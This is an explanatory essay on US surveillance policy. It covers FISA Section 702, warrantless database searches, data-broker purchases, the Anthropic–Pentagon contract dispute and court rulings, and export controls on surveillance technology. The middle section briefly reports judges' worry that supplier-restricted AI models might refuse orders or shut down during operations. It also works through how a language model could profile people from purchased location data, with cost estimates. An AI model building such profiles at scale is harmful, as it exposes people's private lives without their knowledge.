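The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Before searching someone's home, phone or emails, police normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing the search will produce evidence of a crime. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to location records. Investigators had used a less demanding court order to get 127 days of a robbery suspect's movements from his phone company. The Court ruled five to four that the investigators had needed a warrant.

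A separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), covers spying on foreign powers and their agents. Officials apply to a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one. The judges hear only the government's side.

### How Americans' messages enter the Section 702 database

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies surveil foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the process. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that describes how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The court checks these procedures against the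 statute and the Fourth Amendment, and can approve them for up to a year. Agencies then choose the targets themselves and order American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' messages.

Each target has a selector, such as an email address, so this collection is targeted rather than bulk. But the intelligence director's office estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, and each of them writes to other people. If an engineer in Ohio emails a supplier in Turkey who is a target, the agencies keep the engineer's half of the conversation too. They call this "incidental" collection, a word that EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing by an American privacy group, puts in quotation marks. The agencies know this collection will happen, so it is incidental only in the sense that the engineer was not the target.

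The main dispute is over the next step, in which an FBI employee can enter the engineer's name or email address and read any matching messages without asking a judge. The FBI's figures, which appear in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, put the number of such searches at 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office called the increase from 2024 to 2025 slight, though it was 34%.

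Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that the government should not be able to read an American's messages without probable cause just because the person at the other end was a foreigner. Officials reply that they often search at the start of an inquiry, before they can show probable cause, for instance to learn whether foreign hackers have attacked an American company. The fall in searches has weakened a practical objection about judges' workload, since they would have to consider about 20 applications a day rather than more than 300. The officials' main objection remains, although most warrant proposals make exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent.

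Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has said that the agencies do not use AI to analyse the Section 702 database. He receives classified briefings, so he is in a position to know, but the public cannot check his statement. He may also have meant only language models, and not other tools that use machine learning, such as the NSA's speech-to-text software. Section 702 does not prohibit the use of AI, so the agencies could change their practice.

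If Congress did adopt a warrant rule, it might not cover the most important uses. The proposals in Congress generally apply when someone searches with a term that identifies an American, such as a name or phone number. An analyst could ask a language model which conversations mentioned plans for a protest and get back a list of Americans without entering anyone's name.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

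Agencies can also buy information about Americans. For example, a weather app might record a phone's location and sell the data, or pass it to an online auction for advertising space, where every bidder can copy it. Data brokers combine records from many such sources. A 1986 law restricts when phone and internet companies can give customers' records directly to the government, but it generally does not apply to brokers.

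The government argues that *Carpenter* concerned forcing a phone company to hand over records, and that an agency buying data on the open market is not conducting a search. The Supreme Court has not settled whether this is right. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, that it did not think it needed a warrant for location data it had bought. Its staff had searched the locations of phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. The NSA later confirmed to Wyden that it buys some records of Americans' internet connections. These records show which computers exchanged messages but not their contents. ICE also uses addresses from a commercial broker.

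The argument was more persuasive when commercial data meant telephone directories and newspaper archives. The Supreme Court protected the location records in *Carpenter* because they reveal so much about a person's life, and they reveal just as much when an agency buys them. But a foreign intelligence service or a private detective can buy the same records, and it would be odd to bar only the American government from doing so.

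### From harmless records to a profile

To see what AI adds, suppose an agency buys two files about a city of a million people. One records the movements of phones, each identified only by an advertising number. The other is a marketing list of residents' names, addresses and employers. The agency also has an ordinary map of the city. None of these seems to reveal anyone's secrets.

One phone spends its nights in a building where 200 people live and its working days at a hospital with 500 staff. If people's homes and workplaces were unrelated, the expected number of residents who fit both places by chance would be

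1,000,000 × (200 / 1,000,000) × (500 / 1,000,000) = 0.1.

The two places therefore usually point to one person, and the marketing list supplies her name. The map shows that the same phone has been to a fertility clinic three times, to a trade union's office on most Tuesday evenings and to the square where a demonstration took place in May. Although she has told nobody in government any of this, a language model can turn it into a short profile of a nurse who is probably trying for a baby, is active in her union and goes to protests.

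Ordinary software could match the phone to the name. The language model interprets the visits without an analyst writing a rule for every kind of building, and can do it for everyone in the file. A detective might need a day to profile each person. If each person's records came to 20,000 tokens and each profile to 500, Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost a little over two cents a person at the price used earlier for intercepted messages. Profiles of all 260 million or so American adults would cost about $6 million, not counting the cost of the data.

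The profile can also be wrong. The nurse may work extra shifts at the clinic, or the union may rent its hall to a choir. She cannot correct such mistakes, because she does not know the profile exists.

### Short extensions, then a lapse

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. Congress last renewed it for a full term in April 2024, until 20 April 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains. During the debate over that renewal, the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie. It also passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

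Wyden and several cosponsors, including the Republican Mike Lee, tried again with the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026. An earlier version from 2023 would have required warrants both for searches of Americans' messages and for purchases of their data. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) describes the new bill as largely repackaged and objects that Congress had rejected the same ideas only two years before. The Senate did reject them, but a tied vote in the House doesn't show settled opposition. Other bills would have renewed Section 702 unchanged, or added a warrant requirement and narrowed the range of companies that must cooperate.

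None of them passed in time. After a late-night confrontation in April, Congress extended the law by ten days. Writing for the digital rights group EFF in *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) welcomed the extension as more time to win a warrant requirement. A further extension ran until 12 June. On 11 June the House failed to agree on another, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

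Section 702 lapsed only partly because of privacy concerns. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence and told him to start shrinking the office. Democrats refused to support an extension while Pulte was due to take over. Trump said he would oppose any extension unless Congress tied it to an election bill, according to *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026), an account by the trade association ASA. The lapse is therefore weak evidence that most of Congress wanted stricter limits on surveillance.

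### Collection without the statute

Collection continues despite the lapse because, under the law's transition rules, any order in force when Section 702 expired stays in force until its own end date. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that supports reform, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still obey the orders they received and are still protected from lawsuits for doing so.

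The public knows very little about the court's opinion of 17 March 2026. Lawmakers and their aides have confirmed that the court approved the surveillance for a year. On 30 April, Wyden read into the congressional record a letter in which the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, asked the government to declassify the opinion within 15 days. The Congressional Research Service found no published version in June, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* describes the order as still unpublished in December.

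Such opinions can matter a great deal to the debate. One that the government released in 2023 showed that the FBI had searched the database for 133 people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Members of Congress can read the 2026 opinion in secret, but voters cannot know whether the judges found anything similar.

If Congress does not act by March, the government will generally have to go back to seeking an individual order for each target. The court would face nearly 1,000 applications a day if officials tried to keep all 349,823 targets, and many would fail because the target is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one. Cotton and the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, Chuck Grassley, have already urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Surveillance on the president's authority alone could leave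 Americans with fewer safeguards than the lapsed law, which is a risk for those who would rather let the law expire than renew it without a warrant requirement.

### The position in December

In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay endangered lives at home and troops abroad. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Himes and Warner wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes office in January. The plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) points out that the incoming Democratic majority would probably have insisted on reforms.

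On 12 November, EFF and more than 25 other groups objected to adding the law to the defence bill at the last stage without a proper debate. They asked for a warrant requirement and an end to purchases from data brokers. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. In early December, Section 702 was still lapsed, but collection continued.

The government's best evidence for renewing Section 702 is that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on material collected under it, a figure relayed by Michigan Public (2026). This supports collecting foreigners' messages, which few in Congress want to stop. It is much weaker support for searching those messages for Americans without a warrant, because it does not show how much of the briefing came from such searches. Requiring a warrant for those searches would also not protect people outside the United States. An agency could still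 search for a German customer of an American email company without a warrant.

### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic tried to use its contracts to impose a limit on domestic surveillance that Congress had not enacted. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They permitted offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

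In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the talks from emails and sworn statements. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

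If agencies may legally buy the movements of millions of phones, they can probably also lawfully ask Claude to write a profile of each owner, like the one of the nurse. Requiring that uses be "lawful" therefore does little to limit this kind of surveillance. Tapping the same people's calls without a warrant would be illegal whatever the contract permitted. Anthropic's clause mattered only for surveillance that the law allows, and the Pentagon refused to accept contractual limits on that surveillance.

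The clause had two serious weaknesses. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed legal meaning, so the two sides could have argued over whether profiling 10,000 people counted. Anthropic also had no means of enforcing the clause, because it cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude and has no technical control over a model once it is running on the government's systems. Anthropic would probably have depended on leaks to learn of a violation, much as Microsoft learned from journalists that an Israeli unit was breaking its terms.

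### The wording OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic on 27 February 2026. It published only excerpts of the contract and revised them a few days later after heavy criticism.

| Terms | General rule | Profiles built from purchased data on Americans |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's demand | All lawful uses | Allowed wherever the purchase is legal |
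| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden, if the profiling is on a large enough scale |
| OpenAI, first version | All lawful purposes, but no "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information | Unclear |
| OpenAI, revised version | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Forbidden, if the tracking is deliberate |

The first version guaranteed little, because monitoring under almost any internal rule would count as "constrained". Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had described were "safety theater". The revised version is considerably better. It expressly covers commercially acquired data and is more specific on that point than Anthropic's general ban. OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its models without a further agreement.

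But the revised terms apply to intentional surveillance, and they describe the limit as consistent with existing law. If an agency ran a model over everybody's purchased location data to look for foreign agents, it could argue that the foreigners were the target and that the Americans' records were incidental, as agencies do under Section 702. The Pentagon could also argue that a limit "consistent with" the law forbids only what the law already forbids, though the reference to purchased data would then have no purpose. Under either reading, the nurse could not enforce the limit, because she is not a party to the contract.

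It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted this language from one company while punishing another. In a memo on 2 March, its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. Two days later, he wrote to Amodei about the latest draft that "we are very close here".

### The designation

On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems, or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

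Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two different courts, one before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco and the other before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the designation before her, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to a summary published by the legal directory Chambers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, giving more weight to the Pentagon's control over AI during an active war than to one company's financial losses.

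| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Section 4713, on manipulation by "any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, and any error in the timing did no harm |
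| Result | Designation, federal ban and contractor boycott all unlawful | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems |

### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the difference lies in the statutes. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. Neither side disputed that the company could not alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. She wrote that the government's remaining complaint, about "trust", rested on Anthropic's criticism of the government. She stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

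The D.C. Circuit read Section 4713 more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and restrictions built in by a supplier could cause the software to refuse an order. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

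That worry is reasonable for AI models in general, but it applies less well to the contract dispute, because a written ban on surveillance does not make a model stop working. The majority answered that the Pentagon need not investigate every possible use before cutting all ties.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that because "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage, it must mean something deceptive, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor who openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being deemed a security threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) supports her reading. CCIA represents technology companies and had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so its objection to the decision is unsurprising. But the consequence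 Henderson described follows from the majority's definition.

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but the two courts' views on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded from the officials' statements that they wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The cases did cover different measures, and a boycott by every military contractor, including those whose work has nothing to do with AI, looks much more like punishment than a decision to remove Claude from military systems.

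On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. WIRED expects appeals over both rulings to last for years. Until an appeal succeeds, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the wider ban and the boycott have no legal force.

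Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a company that refuses it. They did not decide whether the government may buy Americans' data in bulk or have AI build profiles from it, nor whether Claude is fit for such work. Both rulings would have been much the same if the dispute had been only about weapons.

### Who should set the limit

There is a serious democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's management. If every supplier added its own conditions, the armed forces would have to follow many different sets of private rules written by people nobody elected. Michael also stated that Anthropic had proposed exceptions that would require the Pentagon to telephone in real time, which no commander would want to depend on. A company that is free to refuse surveillance could also refuse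 uses that most citizens want.

Anthropic replied that it was not claiming a say over military decisions. It declined to sell its product for two purposes, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A manufacturer usually knows better than its customers where a product fails. On surveillance, the company could add that Congress has debated the use of purchased data for years without settling the question, so the lack of a ban is weak evidence that the public has approved the practice.

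The strength of each argument depends largely on how many suppliers there are. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from, none of whom had raised such concerns. If so, the government could buy from another supplier despite Anthropic's refusal, and the ordinary remedy was to end the contract. If only one or two companies could supply a good enough model, their terms would begin to work like laws, and the government's objection would be much stronger. Even then, the objection would be a better reason to pass legislation than to call the company a saboteur.

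An AI company's refusal also has limited effect because the Pentagon has other suppliers. It could profile Americans with a competitor's model, or with an open-weight model that it can run without anybody's permission. A warrant requirement for purchased data would apply regardless of which model the agency used.

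## Export controls and the world trade in surveillance technology

A government can restrict what its companies sell to another country's police, even though it cannot require those police to get warrants. Export controls restrict these sales by requiring a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments mostly use them to keep weapons technology from hostile states, but in 2019 the United States used them against Chinese surveillance companies, and in 2021 the European Union introduced a control on exports of surveillance tools.

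### The Entity List and the 28 names

The Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with goods covered by American export rules without a licence. Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide who goes on it. They need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organisation is acting against American national security or foreign policy, or may well do so. They can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

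On 9 October 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies to its Entity List. The companies were the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the speech recognition specialist iFlytek, and Meiya Pico and Yixin. The bureau's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) states that all 28 had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims. It does not describe what each company did, so outsiders cannot tell from the order whether the case against iFlytek was as strong as the case against Hikvision.

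The licence requirement covers everything subject to American export rules, which includes American goods and some foreign goods with enough American content. Officials review applications for most items with a presumption of refusal, but consider a few types case by case, such as items that protect against chemical agents. The requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user.

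An American chip maker therefore needs a licence to sell processors to Hikvision. But the listing does not stop Hikvision from selling cameras to anyone, including Americans, or from buying parts that contain no American technology. Listing a company also did not automatically cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries.

### How the companies fared

Hikvision kept growing after the listing, as its results for Hikvision (2020) and Hikvision (2026) show.

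| Billion yuan | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.66 | 92.51 | +60% |
| Revenue from abroad | 16.24 | 27.22 | +68% |
| Net profit | 12.41 | 14.20 | +14% |

The 2025 figure for revenue abroad covers only the main business, so growth there may have been slightly higher. Growth in total revenue did slow, from 18.9% in the last full year before the listing, according to Hikvision's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), to an average of about 8% a year between 2019 and 2025. It was almost zero in 2025. Profit also fell from 22% of revenue to 15%. The listing may have contributed by making parts harder to get, but the pandemic and the strained finances of Chinese local governments would have hurt Hikvision anyway. Revenue growth picked up to 12% in the first quarter of 2026.

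Hikvision also became less dependent on its traditional customers. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that its overseas and newer businesses together earned more than its main domestic business for the first time. The company's products now include large AI models that combine images and language, so the listing has not stopped it from offering the newer kind of video analysis.

The other companies' results varied. iFlytek's revenue more than doubled, from about 10 billion yuan in 2019 to 23 billion in 2024. SenseTime's rose only from 3.0 to 3.8 billion, and by 2024 most of it came from generative AI. Megvii never listed its shares, and it withdrew its application to list in Shanghai in 2024.

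Separate American rules restrict what these companies can sell in the United States. Congress barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment, and in 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned new models. The FCC announced a wider import ban in June 2026 (AsiaOne, *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods*, 2026). In October it began blocking devices that merely contain smart components from companies on its own list (Smalley, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, 2026). Hikvision has confirmed that it will stop supplying the American market (Security Today, *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace*, 2026).

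These import rules are meant to protect Americans from foreign spying. They give American police no reason to install fewer cameras, because police can buy them from other manufacturers.

### The European test

Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, whether an export needs a licence can depend on how the buyer will use the product. Listed surveillance tools, such as equipment for intercepting mobile phones, always need a licence. An unlisted tool needs one if the national authority warns the exporter that the tool is or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

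The authority can therefore act when the intended use is only a possibility, whereas the exporter's duty to report begins only when it is aware of that use. Member states may extend this duty to exporters that have grounds for suspicion. Without that extension, a company that asks its customers few questions is less likely to learn anything it has to report.

The regulation also defines surveillance tools narrowly, as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information or telecommunications systems. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, ordinary cameras filming public places do not meet this definition. Face recognition software that analyses stored video might, but only if it was specially designed for covert surveillance. The rule is therefore much better suited to controlling spyware than a camera network like Moscow's.

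The American approach is easier to apply, since an exporter only has to check the buyer's name against a list, but a buyer can get around it by ordering through an unlisted company. The European test can apply to any buyer outside the EU, but it requires predicting how that buyer will behave.

### Why cameras, clouds and open models are hard to control

A buyer can use the same camera to monitor a warehouse or the entrance to a mosque. The camera usually only supplies the picture, while a server elsewhere runs the facial recognition software, which the buyer can add years after the camera is exported. A licensing officer would therefore have to judge a use that may not exist yet.

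Cloud services may involve no shipment to inspect. A foreign police contractor can rent computing power by the hour, and American rules have generally not treated that as an export. The provider may know who the customer is but not what the customer is running, as Microsoft found with Unit 8200.

Open-weight models are even harder to control, because anyone can download them for free and there is no customer to check. American export rules generally do not apply to software that its makers have made public. Even if they did, they would not stop Chinese developers from releasing models such as Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, which police in one Chinese province reportedly tried out.

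Controls work better on specialised products with few makers and few innocent uses, such as phone interception equipment. Advanced chips also have few makers, but a camera does not need the most advanced chip. The FCC's first component ban covered chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei. These chips are advertised for surveillance and include software to detect human faces. Chinese camera makers can therefore buy at least some of what they need at home.

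### Does unrest lead Chinese officials to buy face recognition?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) tested whether Chinese local governments buy face recognition in response to unrest. The economists identified 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports. They searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies and face recognition companies. They compared unrest and purchases each quarter in every prefecture, the level of government below a province.

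Prefectures bought more after unrest. About 18 more events (one standard deviation) were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts (0.20 standard deviations) in the next quarter, when the average was 1.7 a quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

A third factor, such as rapid local growth, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. They looked at how local conditions such as thunder changed the amount of unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted in this way led to an even larger increase in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

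This is good evidence that unrest causes purchases, provided the weather affects purchases only through unrest. The economists found that weather alone did not predict purchases, which supports that assumption.

It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduces protest, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most. The economists got around this by asking whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more face recognition. Measured in standard deviations, they estimated

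effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*,

where *A* is how far the prefecture's accumulated purchases are above the average. One standard deviation more technology lowers the effect from 0.92 to 0.69, or by a quarter. Combined purchases of face recognition and high-resolution cameras were associated with a reduction of at least half, but cameras alone had no clear effect.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. The data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost zero to about half, although analyses with other statistical controls gave slightly larger and less uncertain estimates.

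The weather is close to random, but officials chose how much technology to buy, so a prefecture that bought a lot of face recognition may also have recruited more informers or punished protesters more harshly. Beraja and colleagues found no similar effect from AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, or from past unrest. This makes it more likely that the technology itself mattered, but does not rule out every other police measure. The results also do not show whether people stayed home out of fear or the police detained them first.

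Government orders also helped the companies. After winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, they produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. American controls on parts do not reduce this demand from Chinese police.

### Who buys from China and from the United States

Two years later, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international deals for the technology between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold to 136. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Other countries accounted for more than 70% of the deals. For "smart city" systems, which monitor streets and traffic, Germany came second to China, with 124 deals to China's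 158.

Established democracies were also the biggest buyers. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies.

| Supplier | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies are usually richer and buy more technology of every kind. After allowing for wealth, distance and trade in other advanced technologies, Beraja and colleagues found that China's surveillance exports leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies by 22 percentage points, while American exports did not lean either way.

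Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the probability of a purchase that year was about 7 to 10 percentage points higher. There was no such pattern in purchases from the United States, in China's other advanced exports or among strong democracies.

The timing suggests that unrest prompts purchases, but this study has nothing comparable to the Chinese weather data. A government planning a crackdown might provoke unrest and order cameras in the same year. Contracts can also take months to negotiate, so some deals may have begun before the unrest.

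The economists also found that the quality of elections declined more in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest. They suggested that both the purchases and the decline came from governments' efforts to tighten control, and did not conclude that the technology caused the decline. Purchases of American systems during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate was less precise. Of the 21 non-democracies that bought the most from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. A gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence that the technology keeps autocrats in power.

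### What it means to "use" AI surveillance

The best-known count of countries using AI surveillance is by Steven Feldstein, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. His *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found it in at least 75 of 176 countries, and his 2022 update raised this to 97 of 179. The trade study's count of 136 importing countries measures something different, because its deals include sales to private companies.

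Researchers build such an index by searching news reports, company websites and government documents for signs of technologies such as face recognition, smart cities and data-driven policing. A country counts if they find one credible example. The rise from 75 to 97 countries may partly reflect a more thorough search, since Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers in 2019. The update also added social media monitoring as a category. Researchers can easily miss secretive governments.

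Beraja and colleagues checked the 1,300 sources behind the 2019 index and could confirm an international AI deal in only 313. The rest could still be accurate, since a country can use a system it built itself. But a source may describe a plan or a trial, and an announced contract does not show that the system works.

An index of this kind counts Britain and Russia once each, although London's police search for people on a temporary watchlist and Moscow's have used a permanent camera network to detain protesters. The totals also do not distinguish one city's trial from a national system, so a total may rise because of new traffic cameras or because of increased repression.

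In the 2019 index, 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. These figures reflect wealth and openness as much as how closely states watch people. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including London's vans, Moscow's Sfera and an American network of number-plate readers, and found features that make abuse easier in democracies as well as autocracies. These included legal gaps and staff who did not carry out the human checks meant to prevent errors. They chose the systems partly because public information about them was available, so their findings cannot show how common these weaknesses are.

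### Germany and Palantir

Germany sells surveillance technology and buys it from abroad. Its domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, has dropped Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to find people. Police in several German states, including Hesse and Bavaria, have used Palantir's software to search and connect their records.

Many German critics of Palantir object to relying on an American company for such sensitive work. Dropping Palantir reduces that dependence, but a European program that links the same records would reveal just as much about the people in them. In 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that Hesse and Hamburg had given their police too much freedom to analyse data automatically, and that ruling limits the police whichever company supplies the software.

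### Less surveillance, or other suppliers

The trade figures give a rough idea of how much one country could achieve by refusing to sell. American companies accounted for about 9% of the recorded deals in weak democracies and autocracies, and Chinese companies for about 26%. If American companies had refused those sales and the buyers had found other suppliers for half of them, the number of deals would have fallen by less than 5%.

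This calculation gives every deal equal weight and ignores components. The best argument for the Entity List is that Chinese systems may contain American chips or software, so controls on those components can affect sales by non-American companies. The Associated Press found that the flow of American products to Xinjiang slowed from 2019, though Chinese companies have since supplied replacements for some of them.

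Beraja and colleagues found that three of the 23 American companies in their data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced voluntary bans on some sales of surveillance technology, starting in 2018. China's exports already leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies before then, so the bans did not create that pattern.

Export controls have probably made surveillance companies' work slower and more expensive, and moved some purchases to other suppliers. There is little evidence that they have reduced the amount of surveillance, in Xinjiang or elsewhere. They would be more likely to do so if the main countries that supply a specialised tool applied them together, because buyers would have fewer alternatives.

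A government may also have good reason to stop its companies from taking part in abuses that it cannot prevent. By that standard, the 2019 listing succeeded to the extent that American parts stopped reaching Xinjiang's police, even if the police found other parts. Its effect on surveillance is harder to measure. The trade data end in 2021, only two years after the listing, and Hikvision's accounts show its sales but not how customers used the cameras.
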